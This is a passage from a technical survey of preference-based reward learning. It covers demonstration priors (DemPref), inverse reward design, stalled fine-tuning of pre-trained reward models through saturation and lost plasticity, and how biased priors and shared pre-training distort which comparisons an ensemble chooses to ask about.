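The clearest tests of using comparisons to correct a prior come from a method called DemPref. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) extended it. The robot learns roughly what a person wants from demonstrations, then learns the details from comparisons.

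The method uses a simple reward, $R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a trajectory $\xi$ (such as speed, or distance to an obstacle) and $w$ holds their weights. Engineers choose the features, so the robot only has to learn the weights. Before it sees any demonstrations, all weight vectors up to length 1 are equally likely. After demonstrations $\xi_1$ to $\xi_m$, the prior is

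$$b_0(w) \propto \exp\left(\beta_D \sum_{i=1}^{m} w \cdot \Phi(\xi_i)\right)$$

The number $\beta_D$ represents how reliable the demonstrations are. For each comparison, the program multiplies the probability of every $w$ by the Bradley-Terry probability of the person's answer under that $w$. The result is a full distribution over rewards, which gives a measure of uncertainty that a single trained network can't provide.

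Palan and colleagues tested this with simulated users on three tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a goal with a Fetch robot arm. They measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. One demonstration and 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone on driving, 35 on landing and 20 on reaching, so the demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons.

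Three demonstrations worked better than one on landing and, for the first few comparisons, on driving. On the robot arm, learning was slower with three than with one, but still faster than with none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, so adding more of them concentrated the prior further from the true reward, an example of over-regularisation in a simple model.

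The formula for the prior suggests why this can happen. It treats demonstrations as independent evidence, so three count three times as much as one. If they share a flaw, perhaps because the controls make a certain movement awkward, the prior becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. As in the door example, a confident prior takes many more labels to correct. The evidence for this explanation is limited because a planning algorithm, not a person, produced the demonstrations in this test, and the researchers varied only how many there were.

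Another test used either the best or the worst of 100 simulated demonstrations on driving and landing tasks. It included a variant in which the simulated user ranked the demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the winner replaced the demonstration in the next question. Letting the user reject the demonstration directly helped most when it was poor. On driving, the ordinary version needed about 20 questions to match what the variant achieved in 10 after a good demonstration, and far more than 25 after a bad one.

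Real demonstrations can be misleading too. In a study with 15 people and a physical Fetch robot, Palan and colleagues compared DemPref, which used one demonstration and 15 comparisons, with a standard method that used five demonstrations alone. Many participants found the arm hard to steer. The standard method often gave too much weight to avoiding an obstacle, and when the researchers moved the obstacle closer, some robots didn't try to reach the goal. Participants rated DemPref's robots as significantly better at the task, though not easier to train. Some complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question.

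A skilled demonstrator may not solve the problem, because people don't always want a robot to behave as they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Demonstrations would therefore give the car a prior that is too aggressive, and passengers would have to correct it with comparisons.

Bıyık and colleagues also proved that collecting demonstrations before comparisons is best. The order matters because the program chooses its questions using what it has already learned, so questions chosen after a demonstration tend to be more informative. For the same data, exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior in any order. In their simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. They gave the program an almost ideal demonstration (the best of 500,000 trajectories for that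 user), so the result is weak evidence about what to do with misleading ones. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of reward learning, follows the same order and lets users skip the demonstrations.

The program can also use a rule from Bıyık and colleagues to determine when to stop asking questions. It stops once the best remaining question would provide too little information, on average, to justify the time or effort it takes. This rule could work poorly when the prior is misleading. If a prior is confident, the expected information from any answer is low, so the program may stop after a handful of questions, even though confident priors take the most labels to overrule. Requiring a minimum number of questions would be a simple safeguard.

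### Treating a given reward as evidence

A hand-written reward can also serve as a prior, and it can be wrong about situations its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats such a reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and takes into account the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

Their example is a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. It includes no penalty for lava, because there was no lava where she tested the robot. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive through lava. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in the test environment, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she considers lava safe.

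Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalise this by assuming that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she wants in the training environment. In one of their approximations, the program works out how the robot would behave there under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if it came from $\beta$ human demonstrations. A larger $\beta$ means more trust in the designer, so the strength of the prior is again a number of imaginary observations. None of the imaginary demonstrations involves lava, so the weight on lava remains uncertain.

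Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot act on that uncertainty by sampling plausible rewards and choosing the route that did best under the worst of them. On simulated maps, it entered lava much less often than a robot that optimized the reward as written. This worked even when the robot had no lava detector and relied on 50 raw sensor readings. It worked less well when the designer had based her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

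The same reasoning suggests that the width of a pre-trained reward model's prior should depend on how much evidence supports each score, rather than being a Gaussian with one value of $s$ for everything. A model trained on doors with working handles has good evidence about those doors and almost none about doors with broken handles. Its prior should be narrow for working handles and wide for broken ones, so that a few comparisons on a door with a broken handle are enough to change its scores. Short training from pre-trained weights instead leaves the old score in place for anything the new labels rarely cover, whether or not the old data supported it.

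Inverse reward design has its own drawbacks. A robot that avoids whatever it is unsure about will also avoid good surprises, such as the unexpected pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. Their method also uses linear rewards, and they warn that it won't work well unless the prior gives some probability to a reward close to the true one, so it can't make up for a missing feature.

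Later work relaxed some of these requirements. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the written reward linear but allows any set of possible true rewards for which Bayesian inference is practical. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the program combines them as independent evidence about a single true reward. She no longer has to find one reward that works in every environment, but the true reward remains uncertain in situations that none of her environments include.

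## Why fine-tuning a pre-trained reward network can stall

A user may fail to correct a pre-trained reward model, even with plenty of comparisons that show the new behaviour, because its network has stopped learning. Training changes each weight according to the gradient of the loss, so if the gradients are close to zero, the old scores barely change.

### The Button-press experiment

Cao and colleagues first trained a reward model for Meta-World's button-pressing task on 50 demonstrations, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). In AIRL, a network called a discriminator learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, while the policy learns to make the two look alike. The discriminator then supplies the reward. When they fine-tuned this reward on comparisons, the policy's success rate levelled off at 20%. It reached 100% when they left the same reward unchanged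 and learned a correction to add to it.

A shortage of labels doesn't explain the 20%, since PEBBLE learned the task from scratch in the same study and reached 94% with 5,000 comparisons and 59% with only 1,000. The demonstrations had also produced a usable reward, because the policy trained alongside the discriminator ended up pressing the button every time.

The first version of the study, from July 2025, described the fine-tuning as unstable. A later revision reports the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, and its pattern looks more like a stall. When training switches from demonstrations to comparisons, after 400,000 steps, the norm immediately drops almost to zero, and the model hardly changes from then on. This measurement may come from a different run than the 20% result, because the prior in the main experiments was pre-trained for 1 million steps. Cao and colleagues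 don't report how many of the labels the fine-tuned model predicted correctly, which would have ruled out several possible causes.

### Whether a change of loss is enough

Cao and colleagues attribute the stall to a mismatch between two losses. They write that pre-training minimises a squared error and fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy, so the gradients differ in size and direction when one loss replaces the other. The timing supports this explanation, but a change in direction doesn't make a gradient small. A change in size can slow training for a while, because Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. With their AIRL settings, Adam would need about 9,000 steps to adjust fully to gradients 100 times smaller. That could ruin a short run, but it wouldn't make the gradient vanish.

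Their account of the pre-training is also inconsistent. The appendix that explains the stall mentions a squared error, but they trained the model as an AIRL discriminator, which is a classifier and normally uses a cross-entropy loss. If they used cross-entropy, the two losses were much more alike than the explanation assumes.

Changing the loss between training stages doesn't always cause a stall. In *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) first fitted a reward model to a constant by regression, then trained it on comparisons with the cross-entropy loss. It learned better than models that skipped the first stage, but the tasks were tiny and the regression was brief.

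A network can also fail to learn without a switch from regression to classification. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a test on a value network, which predicts how much reward an agent will collect in future. After ordinary training, many of its units were dormant, producing almost no output. The researchers then trained it by regression to copy a better network. Its performance got worse, while a fresh network trained on the same targets kept improving. Such value networks already learn by regression, so a change to classification can't have been the cause.

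The gradient on Button-press could also have dropped suddenly when the comparisons began because the pre-trained model already ranked most pairs correctly, even if nothing was wrong with the network. The discriminator learned from single time steps, but a comparison adds up the scores of 50. If the pre-trained model scores the better segment just 0.1 higher at each step, the total gap is 5, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 99.3%. That comparison then produces almost no gradient. The policy's poor performance would still be odd, but a reward can rank most pairs correctly and still be hard to learn from.

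### Saturated outputs

If the model was wrong about many pairs, the Bradley-Terry formula makes the tiny gradient harder to explain. When the user prefers segment A, the derivative of the loss with respect to A's total score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial R_A} = -\big(1 - P(A \succ B)\big)$$

The gradient's size is 0.05 if the model already scores A 3 points ahead, 0.5 if it scores the segments equally, and 0.95 if it scores A 3 points behind. A confidently wrong prediction therefore gives nearly the largest possible gradient. The gradient can vanish in that case only if something between the score and the weights blocks it.

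A bounded output can do this. Reward models often pass their final output through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Training multiplies the gradient by the derivative of tanh, which is $1 - \tanh^2(z)$ for an input $z$:

| Input $z$ | Score, $\tanh(z)$ | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.9993 | 0.0013 |

A tanh output is saturated at an input of 4, so even a large change in the input barely moves the score. Suppose the reward model of the robot that has learned to close doors by the handle has an input of 4 at every step of using the handle and −4 at every step of a shove. Over 50 steps, the shove scores about 100 points lower. When the user picks the shove, the gradient at the total score is almost 1, but tanh cuts it to 0.0013 before it reaches any weights. In a fresh network whose inputs are near 0, the same label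 gives a gradient of about 0.5, some 370 times larger.

Adam can partly compensate for small gradients by rescaling them. But when the input to tanh exceeds about 9, 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh to exactly 1 and its derivative to exactly 0, so rescaling has no effect with any optimiser.

Saturation has halted training in other networks. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther et al., 2024) describes policies that learn to control simulated robots from camera images. Their tanh outputs saturated in many runs and stayed saturated in the runs that failed. Rescaling the features that feed the last layer helped.

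There is no direct evidence that saturation occurred on Button-press. It would explain a gradient near zero, but it fits the timing less well, since outputs that saturated during pre-training should also have weakened the gradient before the loss changed. Recording the inputs to the last layer's tanh, if the network had one, would be an easy way to check.

### Warm starts

A pre-trained network can also learn its new labels perfectly and still be less accurate on unseen data than a network trained from scratch. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) warm-started an image classifier by training it on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, before training it on the whole set. They trained a second classifier on the whole set from scratch. Both fitted their training images, but with the Adam optimizer the warm-started classifier labeled 74.4% of new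 images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the second. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%.

The two halves were random samples of the same photographs, so the result can't come from a conflict between an old task and a new one. A few passes over the first half were enough to cause the problem. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and only one best solution, was barely affected. Ash and Adams could find training settings that closed the gap, but those runs took as long as training from scratch. Their final weights also had little in common with the starting ones, which suggests that the effects of the first round of training had been lost.

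The warm-start problem is different from the stall. Warm-started networks had much larger gradients on new images than on old ones, whereas the gradient on Button-press disappeared. A reward model with the warm-start problem would predict the user's labels well but misjudge behaviour she hadn't labelled. PEBBLE might be vulnerable because it keeps training one reward model as labels arrive. When Ash and Adams added images in batches of 1,000, the gap between warm-started and fresh networks grew with each batch.

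They also pre-trained on one set of images and fine-tuned on another. Pre-training often helped when the second set was small, but with more data, training from scratch frequently did better. When the two sets were very different, training from scratch was sometimes better at every size of the second set. This resembles Hejna and Sadigh's prediction about tasks far from the old ones, and suggests that the number of labels matters as well as how different the tasks are. Pre-training probably helps a user with 100 comparisons, but may not help one with 5,000, as on Button-press.

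### The primacy bias

In reinforcement learning, early data can do much more harm than it did to the image classifiers. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let an agent that controls a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those points alone. They then trained the agent normally, but it still hadn't recovered after collecting almost a million new data points.

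That training setup is unrealistic, but the agent also performed badly with nine updates per step, which is much more realistic. Nikishin and colleagues then gave all the data the failing agent had collected to a new agent with fresh weights. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance, which showed that the data was good enough. A user whose robot won't let go of the handle can run the equivalent test by training a second reward model from scratch on the same comparisons.

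These experiments involved policies and value networks, but a reward model is more like a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next, because both learn from a growing set of recorded behaviour. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, found that updating a world model five or ten times as often as usual clearly hurt performance. Resetting the agent's networks, the standard remedy, made performance worse. Resetting part of the world model made its predictions more accurate and improved performance on three of four simulated robot tasks. With a second algorithm, performance rose only from 762 to 783 points, well within the margin of error.

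### Dead units, large weights and collapsed features

Researchers now usually call this kind of failure a loss of plasticity, where plasticity means a network's ability to fit new targets. Klein and colleagues define it by a comparison with fresh weights:

$$\text{plasticity loss} = L(\text{trained from the current weights}) - L(\text{trained from fresh weights})$$

Both networks get the same final task and training method. The definition allows the loss function to change between tasks, so it covers a reward model trained first on demonstrations and then on comparisons.

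The survey links lost plasticity to several measurable changes inside networks:

- Dead units. A common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero for any negative input. If its input is negative for all the data, no gradient passes through it, and it can't recover by ordinary training. Dormant units are a looser category, whose average activity is far below that of the rest of their layer.
- Growing weights. Large weights push units toward saturation and make the loss change more abruptly, so that a step of the usual size may overshoot.
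- Collapsed features. The last hidden layer describes each state with a list of numbers. If these lists become nearly the same for different states, the final layer has difficulty giving the states different scores. For a reward model, a shove and a pull on the handle might become hard to tell apart.

It isn't clear which of these are causes and which are symptoms. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause is unknown, and *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) states that the causal mechanisms have still not been clearly identified. According to *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025), counting inactive units and resetting the units identified this way both work less well in newer network designs.

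*Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a falling gradient norm and a rising share of dormant units as the two main signs of lost plasticity. Button-press shows a falling gradient norm, but the gradient vanished all at once, whereas plasticity usually declines over the course of training.

### How much of this carries over to reward models

Hardly any of this evidence comes from reward models. The warm-start results come from image classifiers, and researchers measured dead units, growing weights and collapsed features mainly in value networks, policies and classifiers. The evidence from reward models trained on comparisons is the gradient measurement on one task and Verma and Kambhampati's work on starting weights. The 2025 and 2026 studies named here are also about policies and value networks, which don't always behave alike. In *Network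 Sparsity*, large value networks showed clear signs of lost plasticity, while policies showed very few.

Reward models probably lose less plasticity than value networks. A value network computes its training targets partly from its own predictions, so the targets shift as it trains, and many researchers suspect that this is a major cause of plasticity loss. A reward model trains on a user's labels, which stay fixed. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that in its hardest noisy tasks, instability from shifting targets did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity. Regression toward large numbers is another suspected cause, but it may affect reward models less because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two reward totals.

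A reward model shares other risks with these networks. The segments it trains on come from a policy that keeps changing, and pre-training adds a change of task. World models also learn from fixed recordings of a changing policy, and they have overfit their early data. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that plasticity falls fastest early in training, so a pre-trained reward model could lose much of its plasticity before it starts on the new task.

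### Resetting, shrinking and restoring weights

The simplest remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network's weights to new random values and retrain it on the stored data. Nikishin and colleagues did this with several agents, and it raised one agent's average score on a set of simulated robot tasks from 501 to 656. Deleting the stored data at each reset did serious harm.

Resets also cause a temporary collapse in performance. Falzari and Sabatelli (2025) avoided this in *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* by adding a little noise to the weights every ten updates, with more noise for the weights that affect the output less. On a simulated humanoid, their agent scored 150, compared with 120 for one with resets and 95 for one with neither. The collapse should be easier to avoid in a reward model. Relearning a few thousand labels takes little time, so a program could finish retraining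 the reward model before using any of its new scores to train the policy.

The larger drawback for a pre-trained reward model is that a full reset erases everything the model learned from the old tasks. Resetting only the last layers might be a good compromise. Klein and colleagues report that plasticity loss is concentrated in those layers, and the earlier layers could keep the features they learned for doors and handles while the last ones learn new scores.

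Ash and Adams propose a milder change, which they call shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, it multiplies every weight by a number $\lambda$ below 1 and adds a small amount of noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \text{noise}$$

In tests with batches of images, networks using $\lambda = 0.6$ matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch and trained much faster. In the pre-training tests, with $\lambda = 0.3$, the method did at least as well as the better of warm-starting and training from scratch, so there was no need to predict which of the two would work better.

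Shrinking the weights could have a large effect on a saturated reward model. In a ReLU network with three layers of weights and no bias terms, scaling every weight by 0.6 multiplies the input to the final tanh by $0.6^3$, or 0.216. An input of 4 becomes 0.86, and the derivative of the tanh rises from 0.0013 to 0.51. Before noise is added, every step keeps its place in the old ranking, so the model still scores the handle higher, but the larger derivative allows fine-tuning to change that. This is only a calculation and would need testing on a real reward model.

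Hejna and Sadigh's program goes back to its saved weights after every batch of labels, so damage can't build up from one batch to the next. But restoring the saved weights doesn't help if they are already saturated, because every attempt then starts out stuck. Meta-learning gives some protection because it selects starting weights from which a gradient step improves the predictions, but a reward taken from an AIRL discriminator hasn't been trained this way.

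A common way to preserve plasticity is to penalise weights for moving away from their initial values. This may keep the network trainable if those values are the random weights from before pre-training, but if they are the pre-trained weights, the penalty is the same pull toward the old reward that causes over-regularisation.

Before choosing a remedy, an engineer could check whether lost plasticity is the problem at all. Klein and colleagues describe a method called plasticity injection, which freezes the old network $h_\theta$ and adds two identical copies of a new one:

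$$h_\theta(s) + h_{\theta_1}(s) - h_{\theta_2}(s)$$

The copies cancel out at first, so predictions don't change, and only $\theta_1$ trains afterward. If performance then improves a lot, the old network's inability to learn was limiting performance. A learned correction on top of a fixed prior has nearly the same structure, which may partly explain its success on Button-press.

Reviving a network can do harm. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) studied an image generator trained to score highly on an imperfect reward, and found that resetting dormant units in its critic, a kind of value network, made the generator exploit the reward's flaws more. The dormant units had apparently provided useful regularisation.

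### Random weights have preferences too

A reward model with random weights is also biased before training. Verma and Kambhampati plotted the scores of untrained reward models on small grids, where an agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Standard initialization draws the weights uniformly from a range, but the resulting scores were "patchy", with peaks at arbitrary squares. The agent did much better when a peak happened to lie near the goal, so changing only the random seed could turn a good result into a bad one.

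Verma and Kambhampati's fix uses the states that the agent visits during PEBBLE's exploration phase. They train the reward model once to give all of these states the same score, such as 0.4, and then train it on comparisons as usual. On a 7-by-7 grid, agents trained this way earned more reward than those with any of four other kinds of starting weights, and on a 15-by-15 grid they beat one standard method. The results on the smaller grid are averages over only three runs, and Verma and Kambhampati left robot tasks for later work.

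One of the four alternatives set every weight to zero. This also gives every state the same score, so the reward model starts with no bias toward any behaviour, but the agents trained with it did poorly. This is probably because no gradient reaches any of the weights when they are all zero. At most, training can change the constant added to the final output, which cancels out when the model compares two segments of equal length. The model therefore can't learn from comparisons to prefer any behaviour.

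## How a biased reward model shapes the comparisons it learns from

Even a reward model that can still learn may stay biased, because its own scores affect which comparisons it gets. The user can only compare things the robot has done, and the robot learned what to do from the biased reward model.

### From the prior to the policy and back

In the door example, the usual training loop can go like this:

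1. The reward model scores using the handle above shoving.
2. The policy trains on those scores, so the robot goes to the handle more and more often.
3. The program draws segments from what the robot has done, and nearly all of them show the handle.
4. The user compares one use of the handle with another. Her labels say a lot about how to use a handle and almost nothing about shoving.
5. The reward model trains on these labels. Its score for shoving stays about where pre-training left it, and the policy trains on the new scores.

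As may have happened in Hejna and Sadigh's door experiment, the reward model can fit all of her labels and still keep its bias.

Suppose the robot shoves the door in one segment out of 1,000, and the user has a budget of 100 comparisons. She will see 200 segments. If the program draws them at random, the chance that at least one shows a shove is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

So 82% of the time, she never gets to say that she prefers the shove. She would need about 1,500 comparisons for a 95% chance of seeing the shove at least once, and one label probably isn't enough. If the prior scores the shove 2 points below the other behaviour, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes 16 unanimous labels to make their scores equal. With one shove in every 500 comparisons, collecting those labels takes about 8,000 comparisons, or seven to eleven hours of labelling.

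This assumes that shoves stay equally rare, but the loop can also work in the user's favour. PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that keeps some randomness in the robot's actions. As a rough model, suppose the robot picks each behaviour with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. If $\tau$ is about 0.29, a gap of 2 points makes the robot shove the door in about one segment out of 1,000. If a few labels cut the gap to 1 point, it would shove the door in about one segment out of 33, and the next 100 comparisons would include about six shoves. Two labels would be enough to cut the gap this far if the prior were less confident, with a standard deviation of 1. How quickly the bias is corrected can therefore depend heavily on whether the user happens to see a shove early on.

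A more reliable solution is to add the missing behaviour by hand. Someone could guide the arm through a few shoves, and the program could pair the recordings with clips of the handle. Collecting the 16 labels would then take 16 comparisons instead of 8,000. Palan and colleagues similarly had simulated users rank a demonstration against the robot's own attempts. But this only works if someone already knows which behaviour is missing.

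### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement may not solve this if the reward models share one pre-training. The program first draws a batch of candidate pairs at random, and a batch of 1,000 has an 86% chance of including a shove. Reward models trained from scratch will probably disagree about the shove, because they have hardly any data on shoves and each started from different random weights. Models that share one pre-training may instead all give it the same low score.

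The table shows this with made-up scores for three reward models. The gap is the first segment's total score minus the second's, and the spread is the standard deviation of the three predictions.

| Pair and type of ensemble | Gaps | Predicted chance of choosing the first | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shove and handle, trained from scratch | −2, 0, 2 | 12%, 50%, 88% | 38 points |
| Shove and handle, shared pre-training | −2.1, −2, −1.9 | 11%, 12%, 13% | 1 point |
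| Two similar uses of the handle, shared pre-training | −0.3, 0, 0.3 | 43%, 50%, 57% | 7 points |

The pre-trained ensemble would query the user about two nearly identical uses of the handle and skip the shove. The Bradley-Terry formula adds to the problem because its probabilities change less with the gap when they are far from 50%. Even if the shove's gaps varied as much as those in the last row, from −2.3 to −1.7, the spread would be only 3 points. The ensemble can therefore miss a behaviour just because all its members are confident that it is bad.

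This kind of selection did not improve accuracy in an early test on language models. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) fine-tuned an ensemble of copies of one language model to predict which of two summaries a person preferred. Each copy had its own randomly initialized final layer and trained on its own random half of the labels. The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons from about 93,000 and requested a label for the one the copies disagreed on most. After 4,096 labels, the ensemble was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

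They then replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose probabilities they knew, to measure each prediction's error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that ranking the predictions by disagreement also ranked them by error.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies of the reward model were too alike because they all came from one pre-trained model. If so, staying close to the pre-trained weights saves labels but makes disagreement between the copies a worse guide to which labels to collect. Christiano and colleagues trained their ensembles from scratch, and choosing comparisons by disagreement helped on about three quarters of their tasks. That fits the suspicion, but their tasks were games and simulated robots, which differ from summaries in many other ways.

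### What a shared pre-training seed does

A direct test needs reward models that differ only in their pre-training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pre-trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The versions at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of web text they learned from. For each of three tasks, the researchers fine-tuned every version five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size.

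On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when each picked the best of 64 summaries written by a language model. Two models choosing at random among the 64 would agree 1.6% of the time.

| Size of reward model | Same choice, shared pre-training | Same choice, different pre-training | Overestimate according to models with shared pre-training | Overestimate according to models with different pre-training |
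|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 59% | 30% | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 770 million | 55% | 26% | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 3 billion | 43% | 26% | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The last two columns show how much higher a reward model scored its own top choice than the other models did. For scale, the largest models gave a randomly chosen summary an average score of 0.67 and their own top choice 2.88. The overestimate was only 27% to 47% as large when measured against models with the same pre-training as when measured against models with different pre-training. This comparison has no true reward, so the real overestimate could be larger if all 25 models share an error.

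These differences affected the quality of the final summaries. A single reward model or an ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared that choice with ordinary summaries from the same language model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared a pre-training run, and 90.0% with an ensemble of five pre-trained separately.

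But changing the seed didn't remove every shared error. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot on the average score of five reward models pre-trained with different seeds, about half of its answers became lists. Only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists, and people had chosen those about as often as they had rejected them. All five reward models learned from the same source of text and the same preference data, so they could easily learn the same biases. Five door models pre-trained on the same ten tasks with different seeds would probably all favour the handle too. To make them disagree about the shove, an engineer would more likely need to vary the prior data, for example by leaving the tasks with handles out of one model's pre-training.

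Later research has mostly kept the shared starting model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) attaches several small networks to one frozen language model and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. If the frozen model represents two answers almost identically, none of the small networks can easily tell them apart, so they won't disagree about them.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, two of which use ensembles built on one language model. None was best throughout, and the size and choice of the starting model mattered most. On a standard benchmark, methods that kept the language model frozen gave much better uncertainty estimates if it had already been fine-tuned on about 26 million comparisons. The benchmark probably tests the same general preferences as those comparisons, so the result is weak evidence about users who want something the starting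 model scores badly. The study also didn't test whether better estimates lead to better choices of what to label.

Some methods try to keep ensemble members different from one another. *RewardUQ* penalises each small network for moving away from its own random starting weights. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) tests each reward model on the newest labels before retraining and gives the worst ones new random weights, since members can otherwise converge on similar predictions. Resetting weights this way might also help a pre-trained ensemble, because a reward model with new random weights no longer has the prior and could score the shove differently from the others.

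### Comparisons the current policy can't use

Choosing pairs by disagreement can also produce queries about behaviour that no longer matters. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines why this method often does little better than choosing pairs at random. They found that both methods tend to pick old segments of behaviour that the current policy rarely repeats. Labels on these segments may improve the reward model overall, but they don't help the policy with its next step.

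They address this by drawing pairs at random from the robot's most recent attempts, and on most tasks they cut the pool from the last 100 attempts to the last 10. Their full method also trains the policy more often on recent data and cuts each labelled pair into several shorter ones. With 100 comparisons on a task where a simulated robot learns to walk, it scored 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE and 949 for a policy trained on the true reward. Changing only the choice of pairs also improved PEBBLE considerably on three running and walking tasks. The gains on robot arms were smaller, with success rates rising from 80% to 84% for opening a door and from 58% to 65% for opening a drawer, and results varied widely between runs.

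Hu and colleagues also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the pairs from everything the robot had ever done, hoping to find good behaviour that the policy had missed, but performance fell. Their reward models started from scratch, so searching old data for a shove may still help when the reward model starts with a strong prior. In that case, the prior has influenced the robot's recent attempts most, and the only shoves may date from early exploration. Drawing pairs only from recent attempts could then exclude the clips the user needs.

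Changing the policy may be a better way to get variety. When Hu and colleagues removed the part of soft actor-critic that encourages random actions, their method did worse. In the rough model above, doubling the temperature makes one segment in 33 a shove, the same as halving the gap in scores. The program could then ask only about recent behaviour and still show the user a few shoves. But the robot would also try many other odd movements, and some comparisons would be used on those.

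### Testing a reward on a new agent

Concentrating labels on the current policy's behavior can produce a reward that works only for that policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing a learned reward and using it to train a new agent from random weights, a procedure they call relearning.

Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with 2,000 scripted comparisons in every run. They varied how long the original agent trained while the program was collecting those comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million total steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. Longer training made the original agent better, but agents trained from scratch on its reward did worse.

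McKinney and colleagues think the cause was the behaviour shown in the comparisons. The segments ranged from bad running to good after 1 million steps, but after 8 million most showed a robot that already ran well. A new agent starts out flailing, and a reward model trained on few comparisons between bad and slightly better running can't guide it well. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing only the mix of segments, and longer training didn't cause the same harm in a small grid world.

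These results complicate the advice to ask only about recent behaviour. If the user needs one robot to close one door, a reward that is accurate only around that robot's current behaviour may be enough. Such a reward is riskier if engineers plan to reuse it for another robot or as the prior for the next task.

An ensemble helped in another grid world, where an agent had to stay in one of two rooms. With one reward model, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to no reward. With an average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Single networks sometimes gave very high scores to squares in the other room, which the original agent had rarely visited, and averaging reduced those scores. Averaging works only if the networks make different mistakes, so shared pre-training could weaken the benefit.

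Relearning wouldn't reliably expose over-regularisation. A new robot trained on the biased door reward would probably learn to use the handle, as the first one did. Relearning tests whether a robot can learn a behaviour from the reward, and the user still has to check whether that behaviour is the one she wanted.

### What a prior does for the first comparisons

A prior can also make comparisons much more useful. Suppose an untrained arm touches the door in one segment out of 100. Only about 2% of random pairs would then include contact with the door, and the user would have little reason to prefer either segment in the rest. If a prior brings the arm to the handle in half of all segments, 75% of pairs include contact, and the user can meaningfully answer most comparisons. The user in Hejna and Sadigh's study did skip fewer pairs with the pre-trained method.

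PEBBLE's exploration phase serves the same purpose without pre-training the reward model. Hu and colleagues note that other researchers had the agent imitate demonstrations first. Imitation can also narrow the robot's behaviour if every demonstration uses the handle. Free exploration is less likely to narrow it, but it may give the user many more clips that she can't judge.

A prior makes the first comparisons easier to answer but less likely to show anything new. This is clearly worthwhile for a user who wants the handle or something close to it. But if the user wants the shove, 75 informative comparisons about handles may be less useful than a single one that includes a shove.

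### Pre-training on poor behaviour

A prior can instead discourage behaviour known to be bad, without favouring any particular alternative. *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) introduces such a method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP). It has two phases before the first comparison.

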